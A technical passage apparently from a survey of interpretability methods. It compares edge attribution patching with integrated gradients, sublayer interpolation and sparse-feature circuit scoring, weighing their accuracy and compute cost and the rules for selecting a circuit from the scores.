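Work on image and text classifiers had already produced a score for hidden units that keeps the sum property. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) splits integrated gradients by the chain rule to measure how much of the attribution flows through each unit, which it calls the unit's conductance. The conductances of all units in any hidden layer add up to the total change in output. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that total conductance equals integrated gradients along the path that the hidden units themselves follow, which is the calculation in c(u, v). An edge version would need no extra passes, because EAP-IG's forward passes already compute z_u at every blend.

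Dhamdhere and colleagues also found that the score that agrees best with one-at-a-time ablation does not always select the best set of units. They tested filters, which are groups of related units, in the image-recognition network Inception. For 100 images, they took the ten filters that each method rated highest and compared the scores with the drop in output when they switched off one filter at a time. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient, a simpler score that uses one gradient. They then trained small classifiers on the filters that each method ranked highest for a class of images. Averaged over four tasks, classifiers using five filters reached 69% accuracy for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty filters, the gap narrowed to 88% against 84%.

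Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to the ablation test, which resembles a gradient because it changes one filter at a time. The accuracy results fit the two-gate examples, where a score that does not match individual effects can still be better for choosing a set. The accuracy results are weaker evidence about circuits, because a classifier trained on selected filters can learn new ways to use them, whereas a circuit has to reproduce the original network's output.

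### Whether blended embeddings are valid inputs

A point between the embeddings of "key" and "keys" does not correspond to any text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because language models learn to work with the embeddings of real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) raises the same concern and replaces evenly spaced points on the line with nearby words from the vocabulary.

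Sanyal and Ren's alternative path bends towards the embeddings of real words. At each step, their algorithm picks a word near the current point and adjusts its embedding so that every coordinate keeps moving steadily from input to baseline. They compared this path with the straight line on three BERT-type models, each fine-tuned to classify sentiment on three sets of reviews. One test masks the 20% of words with the highest scores and measures how far the log probability of the predicted class falls; a larger fall indicates better scores. For DistilBERT on a set of film-review sentences, the fall was 0.95 with the straight line and 1.26 with the better of their two paths. Sanyal and Ren report improvements in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

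The results do not show that distance from real words causes the problem. In the ninth combination, RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, both bent paths stayed closer to real words than the straight line, but the straight line did better on the masking test. With BERT, on all three datasets, the bent path that stayed closest to real words did worse on that test than the other bent path.

Circuit finding also uses milder blends. Sanyal and Ren interpolate between each word and a padding token, whereas circuit tasks interpolate between two words of a similar kind and leave the embeddings of tokens that the prompts share unchanged. Keeping the shared tokens fixed also reduces a second problem. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that a straight path moves every word towards the baseline at once. Its method moves one word at a time and keeps the rest at their true values, which is an isolated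 path at the level of the input. If a clean and a corrupted prompt differ in only one token, the straight and sequential paths are the same.

Some direct evidence suggests that models handle blends sensibly. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports experiments in which language models received points between the embeddings of two words. When asked to repeat a blend of "apples" and "bananas", the models were likely to output tokens related to those two fruits and not a third word. They described a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether they said it meowed depended on its position between the two. These results concern only outputs, however, and a network could give a reasonable answer to a blend while relying on different heads from the ones it uses for either word. The gradients would then credit the wrong heads.

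By the sum property, the total across the embedding edges depends only on the losses for the two real prompts, so unusual behaviour between them can change how the total is divided but not its size. Activation patching has a related weakness, because it combines clean and corrupted activations that may never occur together on real text. Researchers can avoid blends by averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than this simpler average on only one of their six tasks, SVA.

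## Interpolating inputs or activations, the number of steps, and the cost

Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, with nothing in between, is the simplest of four procedures that Hanna and colleagues compare. All four give the edge from u to v a score of the form

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \bar g_v,$$

where $\bar g_v$ is an average of the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. They differ in where they take the gradients, and so in how many passes they need.

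### Four ways to average the gradient

EAP-IG interpolates the input embeddings between the corrupted and clean prompts. It runs the network forwards and backwards on each of the m blends, and forwards once on the corrupted prompt. The last blend is the clean prompt, so that run also supplies the clean outputs. The total is m + 1 forward passes and m backward passes. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, m = 5 is equivalent to 16 forward passes, compared with 4 for EAP.

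Sublayer interpolation blends activations inside the network, one sublayer at a time. A sublayer is a set of nodes that the network computes in parallel, such as all the heads in one layer. The method originated in work on sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are learned features instead of heads and MLPs. The program runs the clean and corrupted prompts and stores every node's output. For each sublayer, it then runs the clean prompt again, replacing the outputs of that sublayer's nodes with a blend of their clean and corrupted values. The later layers run as usual, and a backward pass gives the gradients for the edges that leave the sublayer. The program repeats this for m blends before moving to the next sublayer.

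The program must process the sublayers one at a time because an overwritten node no longer depends on the nodes before it. If the program overwrote every node at once, no effect could travel through an intermediate node, and only edges that lead directly to the logits would have a gradient. The number of passes therefore grows with depth. GPT-2 small has 25 sublayers (the embeddings, 12 sets of heads and 12 MLPs), so five interpolation points take 125 forward and 125 backward passes, plus the corrupted run. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, has 65 sublayers.

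The embeddings are the first sublayer, and EAP-IG makes the same runs that blend them. Sublayer interpolation uses the gradients from these runs only for edges that leave the embeddings, whereas EAP-IG uses them for every edge in the graph.

Sublayer interpolation needs extra passes, but it avoids an error that EAP-IG makes beyond the embeddings. Each blended activation moves in a straight line at constant speed, so the covariance term from the previous section is zero. As m grows, the sum of the scores of the edges leaving a sublayer approaches the effect of patching that whole sublayer. In the earlier chain, where z = e² and M = z², EAP-IG gives the second edge a score of 0.67, while sublayer interpolation gives it its true effect of 1.

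However, sublayer interpolation treats redundant heads inconsistently. Suppose two independent heads act as an OR gate. If they are in the same layer, the method interpolates them together and they share the credit, but if they are in different layers, it interpolates each while the other keeps its clean value, so both score zero, as they would under activation patching. EAP-IG splits the credit in both cases.

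AutoCircuit, a circuit-finding library that Miller and colleagues released in 2024, contains a variant that blends all the nodes in a single run. Miller and colleagues do not discuss it directly, so Hanna and colleagues worked out the procedure from the code. At step k, the program replaces the output of every node n with

$$z'_n + \tfrac{k}{m}\,(z_n - z'_n),$$

where z_n is the output that the node computes on the current, partly corrupted run. Since z_n still depends on earlier nodes, gradients can pass through the blends. The variant therefore needs only as many passes as EAP-IG.

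According to this formula, the shortcut distorts the scores. A gradient shrinks by a factor of k/m each time it passes back through a blended node, so the scores of edges far from the logits shrink the most. In a chain where the embedding feeds a node u, u feeds the output, and each copies its input, both edges have the same effect. EAP and the other three procedures score both correctly. The AutoCircuit variant scores the second edge correctly, but as m grows, its score for the first edge approaches half the true effect, because the average of k/m approaches one half. The score of an edge with two nodes between it and the output would approach a third of the true effect. The variant is therefore wrong even for a linear network, where a single gradient is exact.

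The two-ended average, which Nanda suggested to Hanna and colleagues, uses no blends. The program runs the clean prompt forwards and backwards, does the same with the corrupted prompt, and takes the mean of the two gradients:

$$\bar g_v = \tfrac12 \nabla_v L(\text{clean}) + \tfrac12 \nabla_v L(\text{corrupted}).$$

The clean and corrupted runs provide both the gradients and the activation differences, so two forward and two backward passes are enough. If the loss is KL divergence, the clean gradient is zero, so the ranking of edges depends only on the corrupted gradient.

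The table gives the number of passes for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small. Each procedure that interpolates uses five points. The last column counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Two-ended average | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| EAP-IG | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| AutoCircuit variant | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Sublayer interpolation | 126 | 125 | 376 |
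| Activation patching of every edge | 32,491 | 0 | 32,491 |

### Which procedure finds the most faithful circuits

Hanna and colleagues ran all four procedures on their six tasks in GPT-2 small and compared the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. EAP-IG's circuits were about as faithful as those from sublayer interpolation. They were more faithful than those from the AutoCircuit variant on every task except IOI, but more faithful than those from the two-ended average only on SVA.

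These results give little reason to use sublayer interpolation, which takes about 24 times as much computation as EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. It treats individual activations more accurately, but this made no clear difference to the circuits.

Results from a larger model also favour interpolating inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reproduce MIB benchmark scores for Llama-3.1 8B, including one version of EAP-IG that interpolates inputs and one that interpolates activations. The scores are CMD, so lower is better. The two versions are within 0.01 of each other on IOI, arithmetic and the multiple-choice questions about colours. On ARC's science questions, interpolating inputs scores 0.11 on the easy set and 0.22 on the harder one, while interpolating activations scores 0.30 and 0.37.

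If the AutoCircuit variant underestimates the importance of edges far from the logits, that would explain its weaker results, but not why IOI is an exception. Hanna and colleagues did not test for the cause.

The success of the two-ended average suggests that most of the benefit of averaging comes from including a gradient from the corrupted side. The results for EAP-IG with two points support this. That method also averages two gradients, from the clean prompt and the halfway blend, but it did worse than both the two-ended average and EAP-IG with five points.

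One explanation is that the methods differ in how accurately they approximate the integral. The two-ended average is the trapezoidal rule with a single interval, which is exact if the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path. EAP-IG's sum includes the clean end but not the corrupted one, so it gives too much weight to the clean side. If the gradient changes at a constant rate, the average over m points is off by 1/(2m) of the difference between the gradients at the two ends, which is half the difference for EAP, a quarter for two points and a tenth for five.

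Intermediate points are essential when the gradient is small at both ends and large between them. Suppose an attention weight is a sigmoid function of its input, which is 6 on the clean run and −6 on the corrupted run. The weight falls by 0.995 between the two runs. The slope at either end is only about 0.0025, so the two-ended average predicts a fall of 0.03, whereas EAP-IG's five-point sum predicts 0.98. Something similar may happen on SVA, although Hanna and colleagues do not identify the edges that the two-ended average estimates poorly.

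Nobody can tell in advance whether a new task will behave like SVA. The two-ended average is a good choice when compute is scarce, but using five points is safer and usually feasible.

### How many points are enough

Hanna and colleagues also varied the number of points in EAP-IG, trying m = 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 on IOI, Greater-Than and Gender-Bias. With two points, EAP-IG produced unfaithful circuits on Greater-Than, and on IOI its faithfulness curve had the same spike as EAP's. With three or more points, the circuits had similar, high faithfulness on all three tasks. They concluded that three points would probably be enough and chose five as a margin for error.

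The Greater-Than result is odd. EAP uses one gradient, yet it trails five-point EAP-IG by only about 0.1 in faithfulness at the small circuit sizes that matter most. Adding a second gradient therefore seems to have made the circuits worse. The integration error above cannot explain this, because it shrinks with every added point.

The halfway blend may be the problem. With m = 2, it supplies half of the average. Odd values of m never include it; with m = 3, for example, the points lie at one third, two thirds and the clean end. The larger even values in the sweep (10, 20, 30 and 50) include it, but give it a weight of at most 10%. On Greater-Than, the halfway blend mixes the embeddings of two years, and the network may respond to it unusually. Hanna and colleagues did not investigate this, but replacing the halfway point with one slightly to either side would be a simple test.

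The sweep did not include SVA, the one task where intermediate points are known to help, so it is weak evidence that three points are enough in general. Other studies use more. For example, Arora and colleagues take ten gradients when they apply integrated gradients to neurons and other internal units.

Even ten steps is few compared with the original method, for which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between 20 and 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%. Hanna and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that circuit finding may not need an accurate integral, since EAP-IG finds faithful circuits even though its scores are poor estimates of patching effects. The other is that the path is short, because a clean and a corrupted prompt probably produce similar activations, whereas a baseline such as a black image is very different from the input.

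The first explanation is plausible because choosing a circuit requires only a ranking of edges, so even a large error does not change the circuit if the same edges stay above the cut-off. The second explanation fits less well with the failure of two points on Greater-Than. If the path were so short that the gradient barely changed along it, one, two and five points should all give similar circuits.

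The earlier check, which compares the summed scores of the embedding edges with the total change in loss, could test both explanations. A small gap at m = 5 would support the idea that the path is easy to integrate, while a large gap alongside faithful circuits would show that accuracy matters little. Hanna and colleagues do not report this check.

### Which end of the path the points include

Implementations with the same number of steps can give different results because they differ in which endpoint they include. The sum in Hanna and colleagues' formula runs from k = 1 to m, so it includes the clean prompt and is identical to EAP when there is only one step.

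Other code starts from the corrupted input. Arora and colleagues adapted the EAP-IG baseline from the MIB benchmark, and they note in a footnote that with one step it takes the gradient at the corrupted input. This corresponds to a sum from k = 0 to m − 1. The integrated gradients formula in their appendix instead runs from 1 to n, so published formulas don't reliably match the code.

The two sums have all their points in common except the endpoints, so the scores differ by

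$$\text{score}_{1..m} - \text{score}_{0..m-1} = \frac{1}{m}\,(z'_u - z_u)^\top\big[\nabla_v L(\text{clean}) - \nabla_v L(\text{corrupted})\big].$$

The gap shrinks as m grows, but at five steps it is still a fifth of the difference between the two single-gradient scores. In the earlier one-dimensional examples, five points that include the clean end give −0.8 both for the saturated component, whose true effect is −1, and for M(a) = a², whose true effect is zero. Five points that include the corrupted end give −1.2 for the first and +0.8 for the second, so in the second example even the sign depends on which end is included.

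In both examples, the mean of the two sums is exactly right. This mean is the trapezoidal rule, which gives each endpoint half weight and needs only one more backward pass than either sum alone.

The choice of endpoint matters more when the loss is KL divergence, because the gradient is then zero at the clean end and a point there adds nothing to the sum. With one step, only a sum that starts from the corrupted end can rank the edges.

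Hanna and colleagues' finding about m = 2 may therefore not apply to code that starts from the corrupted end, where the two points would be the corrupted prompt and the halfway blend. Users can identify the convention by running the code with one step and comparing its scores with EAP's. If the scores match, the sum includes the clean end.

### Cost

In theory, EAP-IG takes m times as long as EAP because it needs m gradients instead of one. For five points, the ratio of the pass counts above is four (16 to 4) instead of five, because both methods need the corrupted forward pass only once.

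Zhang and Wang timed both methods on GPT-2 small with 100 examples on one Nvidia L40S GPU. EAP took 1.6 seconds and EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds, about three times as long. They don't give the number of steps for these timings, so the ratio is not a precise check on the number of passes. Fixed overhead and noise also affect runs this short. In the same table, a second-order method finishes sooner with five substeps than with one.

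Timings also depend heavily on the code. Zhang and Wang report elsewhere that attribution patching of GPT-2 small's components takes 0.4 seconds per prompt. The edge-level run takes an average of 0.016 seconds per example, a twenty-fifth as long, probably because it processes many prompts in a batch.

Patching every edge separately would take 32,491 forward passes for one prompt pair, which is about 2,000 times the compute of EAP-IG with five points and about 86 times that of sublayer interpolation. If EAP's 1.6 seconds covers the equivalent of four forward passes over 100 examples, one such pass takes 0.4 seconds, and patching all the edges would take about 3.6 hours. For the 1,000 IOI sentences that Hanna and colleagues use, it would take about 36 hours, compared with 49 seconds for EAP-IG. These estimates are probably too high, since part of the 1.6 seconds is likely fixed overhead.

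The compute EAP-IG saves over patching depends on how many components are scored. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits for individual prompts, with 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. The five models in its main experiments have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, so patching these one at a time takes only about 15 to 75 times as much compute as EAP-IG with five points. A researcher with a few prompts could do this patching and get exact effects. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, and patching those one at a time would take roughly 14,000 to 22,000 times as much compute as EAP-IG.

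Moving one component at a time removes the compute saving over activation patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that the 10,240 backward passes per prompt for isolated-path scores in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Judging by the number of passes, a joint path with ten points would take about 35 minutes. Activation patching of the same heads would take about a thirtieth as much compute as the isolated paths.

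Scoring is often a small part of a full circuit study. Zhang and Wang found that measuring faithfulness at the ten circuit sizes that Mueller and colleagues use takes 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method produced the scores. EAP-IG adds 3.3 seconds to EAP's time on GPT-2 small, less than half a percent of even the shorter evaluation. At the estimated 0.4 seconds per pass, sublayer interpolation would take about two and a half minutes, also well below the evaluation time. Reloading the model for each circuit size takes up part of the evaluation time, so more efficient code could narrow the gap.

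Hanna and colleagues encountered the same bottleneck when they repeated their experiments on two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B (1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters). Measuring faithfulness was the slowest step, and it took longer for circuits with more nodes. They limited the tests to 100 examples per task and left out circuits based on activation patching.

The time saved by using EAP instead of EAP-IG is therefore negligible for a study that measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes. The saving matters more in studies like Li and Subramani's, which score thousands of prompts separately.

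## Path-averaged scores for sparse features

Sublayer interpolation made no clear difference to circuits of heads and MLPs, but researchers developed it for much smaller nodes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from learned features, and a single layer has tens of thousands of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit of neurons can be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned features plus an error term:

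$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each v_i is a fixed unit vector, and the non-negative number f_i(x) measures how active feature i is. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct. Training keeps this error small while penalising large feature activations, so most features are zero on any one token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun.

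Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model: one for the embeddings, and one in each layer for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each has 32,768 features. For Gemma-2-2B they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs, three for each of 26 layers, with 16,384 features each. They also asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable Pythia's features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random features 52.8, and the features with the highest scores on a verb agreement task 62.3.

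The Pythia SAEs explain between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations. The remainder may still affect the behaviour, so Marks and colleagues keep each error term as a separate node. Their graph's nodes are therefore feature activations and error vectors, each at a particular token position. The features and the error add up exactly to x, so splitting the activation this way doesn't change the model's output.

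### Scoring the nodes

Pythia-70M has 622,592 features at every token position across its 19 SAEs. Most don't need patching, because patching a feature that is off in both runs has no effect. The averages in Marks and colleagues' paper imply that about 1,900 features are active on a typical token. If the clean prompt is "The athlete that the managers like" and the corrupted prompt has "athletes" instead, activations can differ at the last five words. Patching every feature that is active in either run would then take between about 9,000 and 19,000 forward passes. Gemma's SAEs have about 100 active features each, so the same prompt pair would take between 39,000 and 78,000 passes, and a hundred pairs would take millions.

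The first-order score avoids these passes. Changing feature i moves the activation along v_i, so the gradient of the metric m with respect to f_i is v_i · ∇ₓm. One backward pass provides ∇ₓm at every SAE. The code has to treat the error, which is x minus the SAE's reconstruction, as a constant. Otherwise, raising a feature would change the reconstruction and the error by opposite amounts, and every feature's gradient would be zero.

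Marks and colleagues also use a path-averaged score. For a node whose activation is a on the clean run and a′ on the corrupted run, it is

$$\text{score}(a) = (a' - a)^\top\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\Big(\tfrac{k}{N}\,a + \big(1 - \tfrac{k}{N}\big)\,a'\Big),$$

with N = 10. The sum includes the corrupted end and leaves out the clean one. In their agreement experiments, m is the log probability of the verb that fits the corrupted prompt minus that of the verb that fits the clean one. A positive score therefore means that the node supports the clean answer.

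The program can interpolate nodes together as long as none of them depends on another, which is true of all the features and errors in one SAE. Blending them all by the same fraction blends the activation x itself. If ḡ is the average of ∇ₓm over the ten blends, the score of feature i is therefore

$$\text{score}(f_i) = (f'_i - f_i)\,v_i^\top \bar g.$$

Scoring all the features of an SAE takes ten gradients, however many features there are. As with any sublayer, the scores approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. For a residual-stream SAE, this effect is the full difference in m between the clean and corrupted prompts, because all information at that depth passes through the residual stream. Features in the same SAE change together along the path, so redundant features share the credit, as redundant heads in one layer do.

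Interpolating activations suits features better than interpolating embeddings. A feature's activation is a single number, and on this path it moves steadily from its clean value to its corrupted one. The SAE could activate a feature on a blend of embeddings even if that feature is off for both real prompts. Interpolating activations also works without a corrupted prompt. Marks and colleagues study some behaviours on ordinary text that has no natural counterpart. For these they set a′ to zero, so the path gradually reduces the feature's activation to zero.

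### Edges, thresholds and aggregation

Marks and colleagues keep the nodes whose average score has an absolute value above a threshold T_N. Using the absolute value retains nodes that work against the behaviour as well as nodes that support it. They then score the edges between the remaining nodes and apply a second threshold, T_E.

The score of an edge from u to d estimates how much m changes if d responds to the corrupted value of u while every node between them keeps its clean value. It multiplies two gradients by the change in u:

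$$\text{score}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u d \;\cdot\; (u' - u).$$

The second gradient, ∇_u d, covers only the direct connection, so the program blocks gradients at all the intermediate nodes when computing it. In EAP, a node's input is a plain sum of earlier nodes' outputs, but a feature's activation depends on earlier nodes through the layers in between and the SAE's encoder. Each downstream node therefore needs its own backward pass, so discarding weak nodes first saves a lot of computation.

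The published formula takes both gradients from the clean run, so the averaging applies to nodes but not to edges. It therefore misses effects on features that are off on the clean run, where an SAE's encoder has zero slope. Suppose d switches on when its input rises above zero, and its clean input is −0.1. If u changes by 1.5 and d's input rises by 0.5 per unit of u, patching u raises the input to 0.65. With ∇_d m = 0.2, the metric rises by 0.13. But the slope of d at −0.1 is zero, so the edge scores zero. The circuit will therefore omit edges into features that only the corrupted prompt activates, even if the features themselves have high scores.

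Marks and colleagues combine scores differently depending on the data. If all the prompts follow one template, so that the subject is always the second word, they treat the same feature at different positions as different nodes and average each node's score over the prompts. On varied text, they add up a feature's scores over all positions before averaging over the prompts. A feature that raises the metric by 0.3 at one position and lowers it by 0.3 at another then scores zero, although it matters at both.

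### Accuracy of the two scores

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, compare both scores with exact patching on 30 agreement prompts in Pythia-70M. They show the results as scatter plots and give no correlation values. The first-order score was generally accurate, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the first layer's MLP and in the residual stream of early layers. Path averaging was much more accurate for these nodes, so they used it in their experiments.

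In a newer test on later layers, Zhang and Wang used SAEs of 24,576 features to split the residual stream at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. On 50 IOI prompts, they patched about 2,500 features at each layer and compared the exact effects with first-order scores. The correlation was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, with average absolute errors of 0.00005 and 0.0007. Adding the quadratic term reduced these errors by more than 80%. They did not test path averaging on features, but it could hardly have improved the ranking.

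These correlations look surprising next to the median error of 42–45% that Zhang and Wang found for whole residual-stream vectors. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the change. If a change in the residual stream divides equally among 100 features with perpendicular directions, each feature's share is a tenth as long as the whole. The relative error from curvature is proportional to length, so if gradients and curvature are similar in each direction, a feature's relative error would be about a tenth of the whole vector's. Adding a feature's output to the residual stream is also linear, as it is for a neuron scored after its activation function.

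The same argument may explain part of the failure in Pythia's early layers. The SAE for the first MLP has only 5 active features on an average token, compared with 69 to 160 in later MLPs, so each feature carries a large share of the activation. This does not explain the failure in the early residual stream, where the first SAE has 59 active features, about the same as in later layers where the first-order score is accurate. Perhaps the amount of network downstream matters more there.

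Neither test justifies trusting first-order scores in every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching on whole layers of two models that control robots. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5 it was 0.10, even after excluding a class of prompt changes on which the methods agreed especially poorly. The first-order score also underestimated effects more in π0.5's later layers than in its early ones, the reverse of the pattern in Pythia. Patching a whole layer makes a larger change than patching a single feature, so the failure may not carry over to features, but it shows that accuracy in one model is weak evidence of accuracy in another.

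### Feature circuits and neuron circuits

Marks and colleagues evaluate their circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In two others, a relative clause or a prepositional phrase separates them, as in "The secretaries near the cars". In the fourth, the verb agrees with a subject inside a relative clause. They find circuits on one set of prompts and test them on another. They set nodes outside the circuit to their average values over the dataset, so a faithfulness of 0 corresponds to performance with every node at its average, not performance on the corrupted run.

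For comparison, they apply the same method to neurons, which here means single coordinates of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. The table gives the approximate number of nodes each kind of circuit needs.

| Model | Features and errors for most of the performance | Neurons for half of the performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 100 | 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 500 | 50,000 |

The comparison favours features partly because of the error nodes. An error node in Pythia-70M is a 512-dimensional vector, so it can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore repeat the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention layers and MLPs does limited damage, but removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupts the model and lowers the highest faithfulness any circuit reaches. Some of the behaviour depends on information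 that the features do not capture. The size of the neuron circuits also depends on the scoring method, and Arora and colleagues report sparse neuron circuits using relevance propagation.

To test circuit completeness, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit and measure the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be close to 0 if the circuit is complete. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminates the model's performance, even when all the error nodes stay in place. With neurons, this takes hundreds of ablations in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The result shows that the behaviour depends on the highest-scoring features, but it is weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because removing a single bottleneck can destroy a behaviour that also needs many other components. The test would also not reveal a missing node that works against the right answer.

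The circuits small enough for Marks and colleagues to label by hand are far from complete in this sense. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until Pythia's circuit had 86 nodes and Gemma's had 223, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21. The labelled features still form a plausible mechanism. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause begins and ends, and later ones promote the matching verb form. More than 85% of the features in these circuits also appear in the circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase.

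These experiments show little about what averaging contributes, because the feature and neuron circuits use the same scoring method. The evaluation also skips the first third of the network, where features tend to respond to specific words that differ between the two sets of prompts. In Pythia-70M, it starts at the third of six layers, which excludes the first MLP and much of the early residual stream, where path averaging improved the scores most.

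The 2024 preprint by Marks and colleagues includes a more practical test of the scores. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. Path averaging with a zero baseline gave a circuit of 67 features. Marks and colleagues inspected these and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as one that responds to female-related words. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The circuit therefore included features that the classifier used, although a first-order score might have identified them too.

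### When averaging is worth the cost

The compute needed for averaging depends on how many SAEs the program must process in sequence. In Gemma-2-2B, ten steps for each of 78 SAEs take 780 forward and 780 backward passes, as much compute as patching about 2,300 features exactly. A first-order pass followed by exact patching of the 2,000 highest-scoring nodes would take slightly less compute, and 2,000 is four times the number that recovered most of the performance. Unlike averaging, however, this alternative could miss early features whose first-order scores are too low to make the shortlist, and its exact patching would give no credit to redundant features.

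Sublayer interpolation handles each SAE separately, so researchers can use different scores in different parts of the network. They could average the gradient for the embeddings and the first layer or two, where the first-order score is known to fail, and use a single gradient elsewhere. In Pythia-70M, averaging for the embeddings and the first two layers would cover 7 of the 19 SAEs. In a deep model, this combination would avoid most of the extra computation that averaging requires, but nobody appears to have published a test of it.

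Averaging is also more useful with a zero baseline, because setting a feature to zero removes its whole activation, while many features change only slightly between matched prompts. Zhang and Wang likewise found larger errors for attention heads in Gemma-2-2B with zeros than with a replaced token.

Accurate magnitudes matter for some questions even when the ranking is good. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) sums first-order feature scores over token positions on IOI and Greater-Than. One of its secondary measures is the number of features that account for 50%, 80% or 90% of the total absolute score. If a single gradient underestimates some features by a large factor, these counts change even if the ranking does not.

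For finding a very small circuit, a better way to choose the set of features may help more than better scores. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs only in the residual stream, at intervals of several layers, and learns a binary mask that keeps or removes each feature. It reports that the mask works significantly better than thresholding scores from attribution patching or integrated gradients. One of its circuits reaches 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Thresholding selects each feature by its own score, whereas optimising a mask can account for how features work together. Path-averaged scores capture such interactions only within one SAE.

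## Selecting a circuit from the scores

Keeping the highest-scoring edges does not always produce a working circuit. An edge can affect the behaviour only if other edges in the circuit connect it to both the embeddings and the logits, so the result depends on the selection rule as well as the scores.

### Top-n and greedy selection

The simplest rule, which Syed and colleagues used, keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores. The table gives the scores for an invented graph with two heads, A and B. The network is linear, so the scores are exact, and the scores entering each head add up to those leaving it. Corrupting the whole input has an effect of 0.75.

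| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A → logits | 0.48 |
| embeddings → B | 0.40 |
| embeddings → A | 0.30 |
| B → logits | 0.22 |
| B → A | 0.18 |
| embeddings → logits | 0.05 |

With n = 2, this rule picks A → logits and embeddings → B. No edge in the circuit leads into A, so A receives only corrupted values and its output is the same as on the corrupted run. The edge from A to the logits therefore has no effect. The edge into B has no effect either, because no edge in the circuit leads out of B. Hanna and colleagues prune such edges by repeatedly deleting every node that lacks an incoming or an outgoing edge, until none is left. Here, pruning deletes both edges and leaves an empty circuit. Pruning does not change a circuit's faithfulness, since the deleted edges had no effect, but it shows how many of the n selected edges were useless.

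Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search that grows the circuit backwards from the logits. Each step looks at the unused edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit, and adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with its source node. In the example, the search first adds A → logits. This makes edges into A available, and the search next adds embeddings → A, with a score of 0.30. The edge from the embeddings to B has a higher score but is not available because B is not yet in the circuit. With the same budget of two edges, greedy search finds a complete route that carries 0.30 of the total effect of 0.75, for a faithfulness of 0.40.

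Growing the circuit backwards guarantees that every node leads to the logits, but not that every node has an input. In the example, the third edge added is B → logits. If the search stopped there, pruning would delete that edge because B has no input. The fourth edge, embeddings → B, provides one. Growing forwards from the embeddings would guarantee that every node has an input, but not that it leads to the logits. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges. They suspect that finding the best connected circuit exactly is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

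On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, first-order scores led to the selection of disconnected edges even with greedy search. When Hanna and colleagues selected 100 or 200 edges by EAP score, pruning deleted all of them. When they selected 1,000 edges, pruning left 807 for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence as the loss. Under both selection rules, EAP had selected many heads without selecting any edge into them. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

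Circuits with the same nominal size can therefore differ in actual size. At 1,000 edges, EAP's circuit has 12% fewer working edges than EAP-IG's, so a comparison at equal n slightly favours EAP-IG if the aim is to compare circuits of equal actual size. The shortfall still counts against EAP, because both methods were allowed the same number of edges.

### Signed and absolute scores

Both rules above rank edges by absolute score. Ranking by signed score would put the edges that oppose the behaviour last. Hanna and colleagues point out that this would raise a circuit's task performance but could omit important components. On IOI, for example, several heads substantially reduce the model's preference for the right name.

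Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0, and three heads independently change it by 4, 2 and −3. The full model then has a logit difference of 3. Signed selection adds the heads in the order 4, 2, −3, while absolute selection adds them in the order 4, −3, 2.

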